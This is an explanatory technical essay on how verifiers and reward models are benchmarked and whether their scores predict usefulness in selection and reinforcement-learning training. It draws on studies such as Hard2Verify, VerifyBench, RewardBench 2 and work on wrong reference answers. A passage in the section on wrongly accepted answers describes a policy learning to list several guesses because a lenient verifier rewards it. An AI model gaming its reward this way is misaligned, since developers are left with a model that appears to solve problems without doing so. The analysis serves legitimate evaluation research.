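Testing a verifier on one response at a time requires a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" for each. If the verifier outputs a number, the tester must choose a threshold to turn it into a verdict. Suppose three correct responses score 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55, and three incorrect ones score 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Every correct response scores higher than every incorrect one, and a threshold of 0.5 gives 100% accuracy. A threshold of 0.8 rejects two of the correct responses and lowers accuracy to 67%.

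For the process reward models on Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues tried 17 thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on 100 responses and kept the one with the best combined result on their three tasks. They report that performance could vary considerably with the threshold. A higher threshold catches more wrong steps but also rejects more sound proofs, because a proof passes only if every step meets the threshold. If its mistakes were independent, a model that accepts 90% of correct steps would accept a sound ten-step proof only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. At its chosen threshold, Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 96% of the flawed proofs and 82% of the sound ones.

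Even with a sensible threshold, accuracy depends on the mix of responses. If a share s of them is correct,

accuracy = s × (share of correct responses accepted) + (1 − s) × (share of incorrect responses rejected)

Always answering "incorrect" scores 50% on the main VerifyBench set by Yan and colleagues but 70.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, where 709 of the 1,000 responses are incorrect. Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B both scored above 93% on the main set, but only 70.6% and 71.8%, respectively, on the hard set.

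Accuracy doesn't show whether a checker's errors come from rejecting correct responses or accepting incorrect ones. The rule-based checker Math-Verify scored 76.0%, or 760 correct verdicts on 1,000 responses, of which 291 were correct and 709 incorrect. It could have reached that score by rejecting every incorrect response and accepting only 51 (18%) of the correct ones, or by accepting every correct response and rejecting only 469 (66%) of the incorrect ones. In training, a checker of the first kind would withhold the reward from most correct answers, and one of the second kind would reward about a third of the incorrect ones.

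The same check is worth making for each part of a benchmark. The step counts and label shares that Fan and colleagues publish for AgentProcessBench imply that about 77% of the steps from BFCL, the function-calling test, are labelled +1, so a judge that always answers +1 would score about 77% on them. Only three of the 20 judges scored higher. GPT-5.2 scored 71.6%, and 64.9% with reasoning turned on. The judges that scored lower may still be more useful than one that always answers +1, which would never find an error, but their accuracy alone is not evidence of that.

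### Balanced accuracy and balanced F1

Pandit and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring accuracy separately on correct and on incorrect items. Call the two rates x and y:

balanced accuracy = (x + y) / 2

balanced F1 = 2xy / (x + y)

The first score is the ordinary mean of the rates, and the second is their harmonic mean. Neither depends on how many items of each kind the benchmark contains.

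If a paper reports both numbers, a reader can recover the two rates. Write A for balanced accuracy and F for balanced F1. The rates add up to 2A, and their product is A × F, so they must be

A ± √(A × (A − F))

For Llama-3.3-70B on Hard2Verify's steps, A is 54.28 and F is 18.37. The square root is √(54.28 × 35.91), or 44.15, which gives rates of 98.4% and 10.1%. The formula doesn't show which rate is for correct steps and which is for wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues report that weak verifiers accept nearly everything, so the higher rate must be for correct steps, which their full results confirm. Llama accepted about 1,063 of the 1,080 correct steps and caught 79 of the 780 wrong ones.

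The next table compares Llama and GPT-5 with three verifiers that don't read the proofs at all.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 100 | 0 | 58.1 | 50 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% of steps at random | 90 | 10 | 56.5 | 50 | 18 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 61.4 | 54.3 | 18.4 |
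| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

Any verifier that ignores the proof gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, but its balanced F1 depends on how many steps it accepts. If it accepts a share p of steps at random, its balanced F1 is 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A balanced F1 below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a verifier is worse than guessing. Llama, for example, scores 18.4% but is slightly better than chance at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

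A balanced accuracy below 50% is a stronger warning. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 51.6% of the correct steps but 74.5% of the wrong ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 38.5%. Reversing all its verdicts would have raised this to 61.5%.

Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 can rank verifiers differently. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B beat UniversalPRM-7B on balanced accuracy, 67.9 to 64.2, but lost on balanced F1, 54.7 to 60.3, because it caught fewer wrong steps. Which verifier is better depends on how serious a missed error is. Developers could decide if benchmarks published both the share of wrong steps caught and the share of correct steps accepted.

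Balanced F1 is easily confused with ordinary F1, which combines precision and recall, especially because ProcessBench calls its balanced version "F1". Ordinary F1 depends on the mix of correct and wrong items and on which kind the tester is looking for. The same Llama verdicts give an ordinary F1 of about 18% if the task is to find wrong steps and about 75% if it is to find correct ones.

### First-error accuracy

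When a verifier has to name the first wrong step, the simplest measure is the share of items on which its answer matches the label. Fan and colleagues use this measure for agent runs. It has the same weakness as ordinary accuracy, since a verifier that never reports an error can be marked correct on every error-free run.

Hard2Verify shows how much a score can depend on the formula. With the prompt that asks directly for the first error, Llama-3.3-70B got 41 of the 42 sound proofs right and 2 of the 158 flawed ones. That gives an accuracy of 21.5%, a balanced accuracy of 49.4% and a balanced F1 of 2.5. Answering "no error" every time would give 21%, 50% and 0.

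Random guessing scores far below 50 on this task, because a guesser has to name the right step as well as notice an error. A guesser that answers "no error" half the time and otherwise picks one of ten steps at random will be right on 50% of the sound proofs and 5% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of about 9. Changing how often it answers "no error" can raise this to about 12 at most. Pandit and colleagues take 50 as the score for random guessing on this task too, and conclude that the best process reward models do much worse than that. Against the lower baseline, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's 37.3 is weak but well above guessing, while Skywork-PRM-7B's 8.4 is about what guessing would give.

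### What the average weights

A benchmark's overall score also depends on how its builders combine the scores from its parts. Malik and colleagues give RewardBench 2's six domains equal weight, so each of the 102 prompts in the ties domain counts nearly five times as much as each of the 495 in the focus domain. On this average, Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) is ahead of the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B (76.7). If every prompt counted equally, QRM would lead by about 83 to 80, because it does well in the large safety and focus domains and badly in the small instruction-following one.

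Fan and colleagues pool all steps instead, so long runs count more. About 40% of the steps come from τ²-Bench, a test of agents in long customer-service conversations, and only about 10% from HotpotQA. GPT-5.2-Chat, which did best on τ²-Bench, has a pooled step score of 74.8%, while the plain average of its four results is 73.2%.

Either weighting is acceptable. Equal weights suit a benchmark whose domains test separate skills, but they make the total score depend more on the smallest and noisiest domains.

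### Prompt format and answer order

When Pandit and colleagues replaced the direct first-error prompt with one that asks for a verdict on every step, balanced accuracy rose for 19 of the 23 general models, but balanced F1 rose for only 12. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, balanced accuracy rose from 26.5 to 48.1 while balanced F1 fell from 16.4 to 10.7. The model had become more lenient. The rates recovered from these scores show that it recognised 38 of the 42 sound proofs, up from 18, but located only 9 of the 158 first errors, down from 16.

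Changing the prompt can also create a gap between two models that had seemed equal. With the direct prompt, gpt-oss-20b and Seed-OSS-36B both had a balanced F1 of about 45, but with the step-by-step prompt gpt-oss-20b was 24 points ahead. Pandit and colleagues advise developers to find the better prompt for each verifier. This is good advice for someone about to use a verifier, but a benchmark that lets each model have its own prompt should choose those prompts on separate items, so that no model gains from a prompt that happens to suit the test items.

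When a judge reads several responses in one prompt, their order can affect its score. Suppose a judge can identify the better response in 60% of pairs and otherwise picks whichever comes first. If the tester shuffles the order, the judge will also be right on half of the other 40%, for a score of 80%. If the better response always came first, the judge would score 100%.

JudgeBench shows each pair in both orders, which exposes the habit. If a pass requires the right choice both times, this judge scores 60%. The stricter rule also lowers the chance level to 25% for a judge that guesses independently each time. Trained reward models avoid order effects by scoring each response separately. When general language models score responses this way, tied ratings become a problem again.

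### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the responses that a scorer might meet, and a different sample would have given a different score. For a score p on n independent items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. A verifier that is right on 80% of 200 responses has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. With 1,000 responses it would run from 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

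This interval is too narrow for Hard2Verify, because its 200 responses answer only 80 problems. A verifier may misjudge every proof of a problem that is too hard for it, so two or three proofs of the same problem provide less information than proofs of different problems. If the correlation between verdicts on the same problem were 0.3, the 200 responses would provide about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the interval would widen from ±5.5 points to ±6.7.

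Balanced measures are less certain still, because half of the score depends on the smaller group. On the first-error task, GPT-5 correctly judged 33 of the 42 sound proofs and 99 of the 158 flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy was 70.6%, with an interval from about 63% to 78% even if the proofs were independent. The results for process reward models are even less certain. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 10 of 18 sound proofs, which is consistent with a true acceptance rate from about a third to three-quarters.

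Steps in the same proof are linked, and a wrong step often follows from an earlier one, so the 1,860 steps provide less information than the same number of independent steps would. GPT-5 caught 78.7% of the 780 wrong steps. If these were independent, the interval would extend about 3 points either side. If GPT-5 always caught either all or none of the wrong steps in a proof, the effective sample would be the 158 flawed proofs, and the interval would extend at least 6 points either side.

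Comparing two verifiers on the same items needs a different calculation, because both face the same mix of easy and hard responses. Only the items on which exactly one of them is right affect the comparison. Suppose two verifiers each score about 66% on 200 responses. On 14 of these only the first is right, and on 6 only the second is. The first leads by 4 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to 8.3. Treating the scores as coming from separate samples would give an interval more than twice as wide, from about −5 to 13. To calculate the narrower interval, testers need each verifier's verdicts on individual items, which a table of averages doesn't provide.

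## Whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness

Even a precise benchmark score only measures agreement with labels. Developers want to know whether a scorer with a higher score will pick better answers or train a better model. To find out, researchers use scorers with known benchmark scores for one of these tasks and compare the results.

### Picking the best response

Malik and colleagues tested how well 113 reward models choose among responses. A small model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests: two of mathematics and one each of programming, instruction following, factual recall, mixed reasoning and chat. The researchers graded only the response that each reward model scored highest. The reward models' average results across the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2.

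A correlation of 0.87 means that differences in benchmark score account for about three-quarters of the variation in results (0.87² is 0.76). The correlation is this high partly because the 113 models range from poor to excellent. Among 14 reasonably good reward models that the team trained, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.65. The benchmark is good for ruling out weak reward models, but a lead of two or three points is much less informative.

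Scores on individual domains can be a better guide. Scores in the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well. Factuality had the highest correlation overall. Focus and ties had lower correlations, which Malik and colleagues attribute to none of the seven tests covering those skills.

The team used a weak model to write the responses because the stronger ones they tried got too many of their 16 responses right. If 15 of 16 are correct, a random pick succeeds 94% of the time, and even a perfect reward model can add only six points. A weak generator makes differences between reward models easier to see, but the 0.87 may not hold for a strong generator working on hard problems.

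For tool-using agents, Fan and colleagues used their GAIA selection test to check whether step labels improve on a verdict about the whole run. A judge chose one of eight runs for each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the chosen run succeeded under two methods. In the first, the judge took the first run it considered successful. In the second, it used step labels to choose among all the runs it considered successful.

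| Judge | Verdict on the whole run | Verdict plus step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6 | 58.5 |

Step labels helped every judge, but with about 53 tasks, the gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini amount to one task each. Choosing the most common answer, which needs no judge, succeeded 49.1% of the time, and only DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Gemini did clearly better. A perfect selector would have succeeded 77.4% of the time.

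Across all 20 judges in the benchmark, step accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy at judging whole runs, so judges that label steps well usually judge whole runs well too. Gemini labels steps more accurately than DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, yet DeepSeek picked successful runs for three more tasks. That difference is too small to show that step accuracy is a poor guide to picking successful runs.

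### Training against a reward model

The evidence from training is less encouraging. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a version trained on preference data without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
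| Built on Tulu, preference data on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, preference data on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark did identify reward models that are bad for training. The worst one, which scored 6.1, brought the policy down to 38.0. Among the nine in the first row, benchmark scores varied by 19 points, but the trained policies' scores varied by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5.

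The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is 0.72 over all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor reward models. Someone comparing decent reward models by score alone would have tended to choose the worse ones for this policy.

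Three of the reward models, one built on Tulu and two on Llama Instruct, had the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The Tulu one scored 68.0, and the policy trained with it averaged 60.4. The Llama ones scored higher, at about 72, but their policies averaged only 54.5 and 55.8. Both starting models were built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training.

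The Llama-based reward models did better than all the others at best-of-16 selection, where the same Tulu model wrote the responses, so they weren't bad at judging its responses. The trouble must therefore come from something that selection doesn't test, such as the size of the scores or how the reward model treats the new kinds of response that appear as the policy changes. Malik and colleagues don't establish which. They repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

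The original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both halves of PPE also placed the three Llama-based models at or near the top, so this isn't a fault of RewardBench 2 in particular. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the data and settings behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model, rather than download the finished one.

The experiment has one policy and three reward models of the kind that failed, so the exact size of the effect may not generalize. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, so a reward model that helped at first and then ruined the policy would look fine in this table. A developer who couldn't test every checkpoint would notice the decline.

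In their training experiment for PPE, Frick and colleagues instead measured usefulness by Chatbot Arena users' votes. Their results support using PPE to predict what users will like. They don't conflict with the PPO results, which were based on test scores and depended heavily on how the reward model and the policy were related.

### The size of the score differences

Pair accuracy doesn't measure how far apart two scores are, but that gap can affect training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that training is affected by both a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores for a policy's responses to the same prompt.

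Suppose a policy gives response A half the time and response B the other half. One reward model scores them 2.00 and 1.00, and another scores them 1.51 and 1.50. Both rank A first, so a ranking benchmark would give the two models the same result. In a simple policy-gradient update, the push towards A is proportional to the difference between the scores, so it is 100 times as large with the first reward model.

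The penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits how far training can go. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best the policy can do is

final odds of A over B = starting odds × exp(score difference / β)

Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05. With a difference of 0.01, the odds of choosing A rise from 1 to exp(0.2), or 1.22, so the policy would choose A about 55% of the time. With a difference of 1, it would choose A practically always.

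Multiplying every score by 100 would fix this example, but it wouldn't help a reward model whose scores vary widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for training with verifiable rewards, handles this by comparing several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This puts all prompts on the same scale, but it can also make a meaningless difference of 0.01 affect training as much as a large difference would.

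The spread of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy, since the reward model may clearly separate one policy's responses but give nearly equal scores to another's. That could be part of why the Llama-based reward models failed to train Tulu. The published results for the 17 runs don't include score spreads, so they can't confirm this.

### Five verifiers in training

Yan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, once with each of five verifiers that are given a reference answer. They then tested the resulting models on three sets of mathematics problems. The table shows each verifier's accuracy on the two parts of VerifyBench.

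| Verifier | Main set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 33.9 |

Yan and colleagues report large gains with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, and say that weaker verifiers may make the policy worse. These results fit the idea that the benchmark predicts usefulness, but five verifiers are too few to show much. If scores were unrelated to training results, the two highest-scoring verifiers would still be the two best for training one time in ten. All five would be in the same order on both measures one time in 120.

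The verifiers' scores on the main set also range widely, from 61% to 95%. The experiment suggests that developers should avoid those with scores near the bottom of this range. It doesn't show whether a verifier that scores 96% would train a better policy than one that scores 94%, which is the choice developers now face.

The overall score may also be the wrong one to use. The training problems were all mathematical, while half of the main set is multiple-choice questions and questions with answers in words. Math-Verify does far better on numbers than on answers in words, so it would do better on the training problems than its 67.0% average. On the hard set, Math-Verify ranks above Qwen3-4B.

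A second experiment by Yan and colleagues had a similar result. They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH, kept the ones a verifier accepted, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. The fine-tuned model did better on all three tests when the verifier was gpt-oss-20b than when it was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 73.1% on the main set, so this experiment also compares a strong verifier with a weak one.

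### Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers

Two verifiers with the same accuracy can affect training very differently, because wrongly accepting an answer has a different effect from wrongly rejecting one. Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a question, two of them correct, and the verifier gives 1 to each response it accepts and 0 to each it rejects. GRPO then adjusts these rewards to the values below. A positive value makes a response more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely.

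| Verifier's mistake | Each accepted response | Each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Rejects one of the correct responses | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Accepts one incorrect response | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question and two are correct. If the verifier rejects one of the correct responses, training discourages that response a little but encourages the other correct one more strongly. If the verifier rejects both, all eight responses get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Wrong rejections therefore mostly waste data, although they can do more harm if the verifier always rejects a particular valid method.

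When the verifier accepts an incorrect response, training encourages it as much as the correct ones. The harm is greatest on questions the policy can't answer yet. If all eight responses are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and is the only one that training encourages.

The effect of a verifier's mistakes also depends on whether they are random. If a verifier randomly rejects a share m of correct responses and accepts a share f of incorrect ones, the average reward is 1 − m for a correct response and f for an incorrect one. Correct responses therefore earn more on average as long as m + f is less than 1. For example, if 40% of verdicts are flipped at random, a correct response earns 0.6 on average and an incorrect one 0.4.

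This may explain the results of Lv and colleagues (2025), who reported in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that training still worked well with up to 40% of rewards flipped at random. Zhu and Kang (2026) object in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that real verifiers' errors aren't random. A rule-based verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so its errors don't average out.

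Repeated wrong acceptances are more dangerous than repeated wrong rejections, which can be fairly harmless. If a verifier always rejects "sodium chloride" and always accepts "NaCl", the policy can learn to write the formula. But if a verifier accepts any response that lists the correct answer among several guesses, the policy is likely to learn to list guesses, because that is easier than solving the problem and earns the same reward.

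The experiment with five verifiers is consistent with this but doesn't isolate it. The hard set has 1,000 responses, 709 of them incorrect, and Llama-3.2-3B gave the right verdict on 339. If it always gave a verdict, it must have accepted at least 370 of the 709 incorrect responses, or 52%. A verifier this lenient would often reward mistakes, and Yan and colleagues blame biased rewards for the poor results with weak verifiers. A cleaner experiment would start with perfect verdicts, introduce the same number of false acceptances in one copy as false rejections in another, and compare the policies trained on each.

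### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer makes a verifier reject correct responses and accept any that match the wrong reference. Most benchmarks for reference-based verifiers can't detect this problem because they treat the reference as correct, so a verifier with a perfect score would still give the wrong rewards when the reference is wrong.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that training on entirely wrong reference answers, taken from a model's own mistakes, came within 5% of training on correct ones when they tested the policy on 500 problems from MATH. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

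They used GPT-5 Pro to find all the valid answers to each problem, then used a program and GPT-5 to remove references that matched one of those answers. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 cases found no mistakes in GPT-5's final judgements. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining problems.

With wrong references, accuracy was 9.0% lower than with correct ones on the MATH problems, and 10.0% and 8.5% lower on two sets of competition problems. The wrong references did no better than a reward for merely putting the final answer in a box. When 10% of the references were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%, compared with 9.8% when all were wrong.

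The correct answers hidden in the earlier data may explain only part of the difference in results. If the damage rose linearly between those two figures, making 16% of the references correct would recover about 1.5%, but the two studies differ by at least 4%. A few correct references could help more than a linear relationship implies, or other differences between the runs could matter.

The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. Wrong references still raised the accuracy of the policy's single answers above that of the untrained model. But when Zhu and Kang gave each model several attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any succeeded, the untrained model did better. Training seems to have made the policy repeat answers it was already likely to give. The policy's average reward was also 149% higher with wrong references than with correct ones, because the wrong references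 came from the kind of mistake it tended to make. A rising reward during training is therefore not evidence that the references are correct.

Random references did much more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random numbers, the policy ended up 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than it had been before training. This may be because a random number almost never matches a response, so most groups provide no training signal. When one response out of 16 does match, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9, so training very strongly reinforces a chance match.

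Zhu and Kang tested five modified training algorithms with half the reference answers wrong, and all five performed 3.1% to 7.3% worse than ordinary GRPO with correct references. One of the five corrects rewards using the error rate, which Zhu and Kang set to its true value. But it assumes that errors occur at random, whereas a wrong reference affects every response to its question.

The most practical test used human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each with a reference query that should retrieve the answer. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training items by hand and corrected 372 (62%). They trained five models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones. The models trained on the original items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate on a separately corrected test.

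Most datasets probably have fewer errors than BIRD, so the loss would usually be smaller. The study also covers only tasks with a definite answer. Still, a developer choosing between a slightly better verifier and an audit of the references should probably start with the audit, at least until a sample shows that few references are wrong.

### What a high score can miss

A reward model can be accurate on standard benchmarks and still have preferences its developers would not want to pass on. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with their behaviour on social questions. In one test, a model scored two continuations of a short text, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it.

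Models with higher RewardBench scores were generally better at social questions with a labelled right answer (a rank correlation of 0.80). They also tended to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37. With only 24 models, a value that close to zero could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that higher-scoring models are more biased about gender, but it isn't evidence that they are less biased either.

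An average over all the stereotypes can hide opposite biases in different categories. The test has 976 pairs about race and 827 about professions. If a reward model chose the continuation that went against the stereotype in 60% of the race pairs and 40% of the profession pairs, its combined figure would be 51%, which looks neutral. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found this pattern in leading reward models, which avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured those about gender and profession.

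A reward model's score on a social benchmark can depend heavily on the prompt. On one set of moral questions, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored the acceptable action higher in 39.4% of pairs with one prompt and in 99.6% with a prompt that gave clearer instructions. A low score may therefore mean that the prompt didn't make the task clear enough for the model. The study also tested only reward models, not the policies trained with them, so it doesn't show how much of the bias a policy would pick up.

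Reward models get some of their preferences from the language model they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models from RewardBench, built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, while Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships. In one pair trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the highest-scoring answer was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

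Neither answer is wrong, so a correctness benchmark would not be expected to detect the difference. The difference was of medium statistical size, and it was measured on single words, which are very unlike ordinary responses. But the same pattern appeared in the original language models before any reward training, and in reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical data. Like the PPO results, this is a reason to consider a reward model's base model as well as its score.

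Verifiers can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5's balanced F1 was 89.5 for deciding whether a whole proof was correct, but 75.7 for finding the first wrong step, even with the prompt that suited it better. If both scores come from the same step verdicts, GPT-5 rejected the proof but named the wrong step as the first error in at least 20% of the flawed proofs. It may sometimes have flagged the step just after the mistake, and at other times objected to a sound step and missed the real flaw. A developer who rewards only whole proofs would not notice these errors, but rewarding individual steps would mean penalising correct work.
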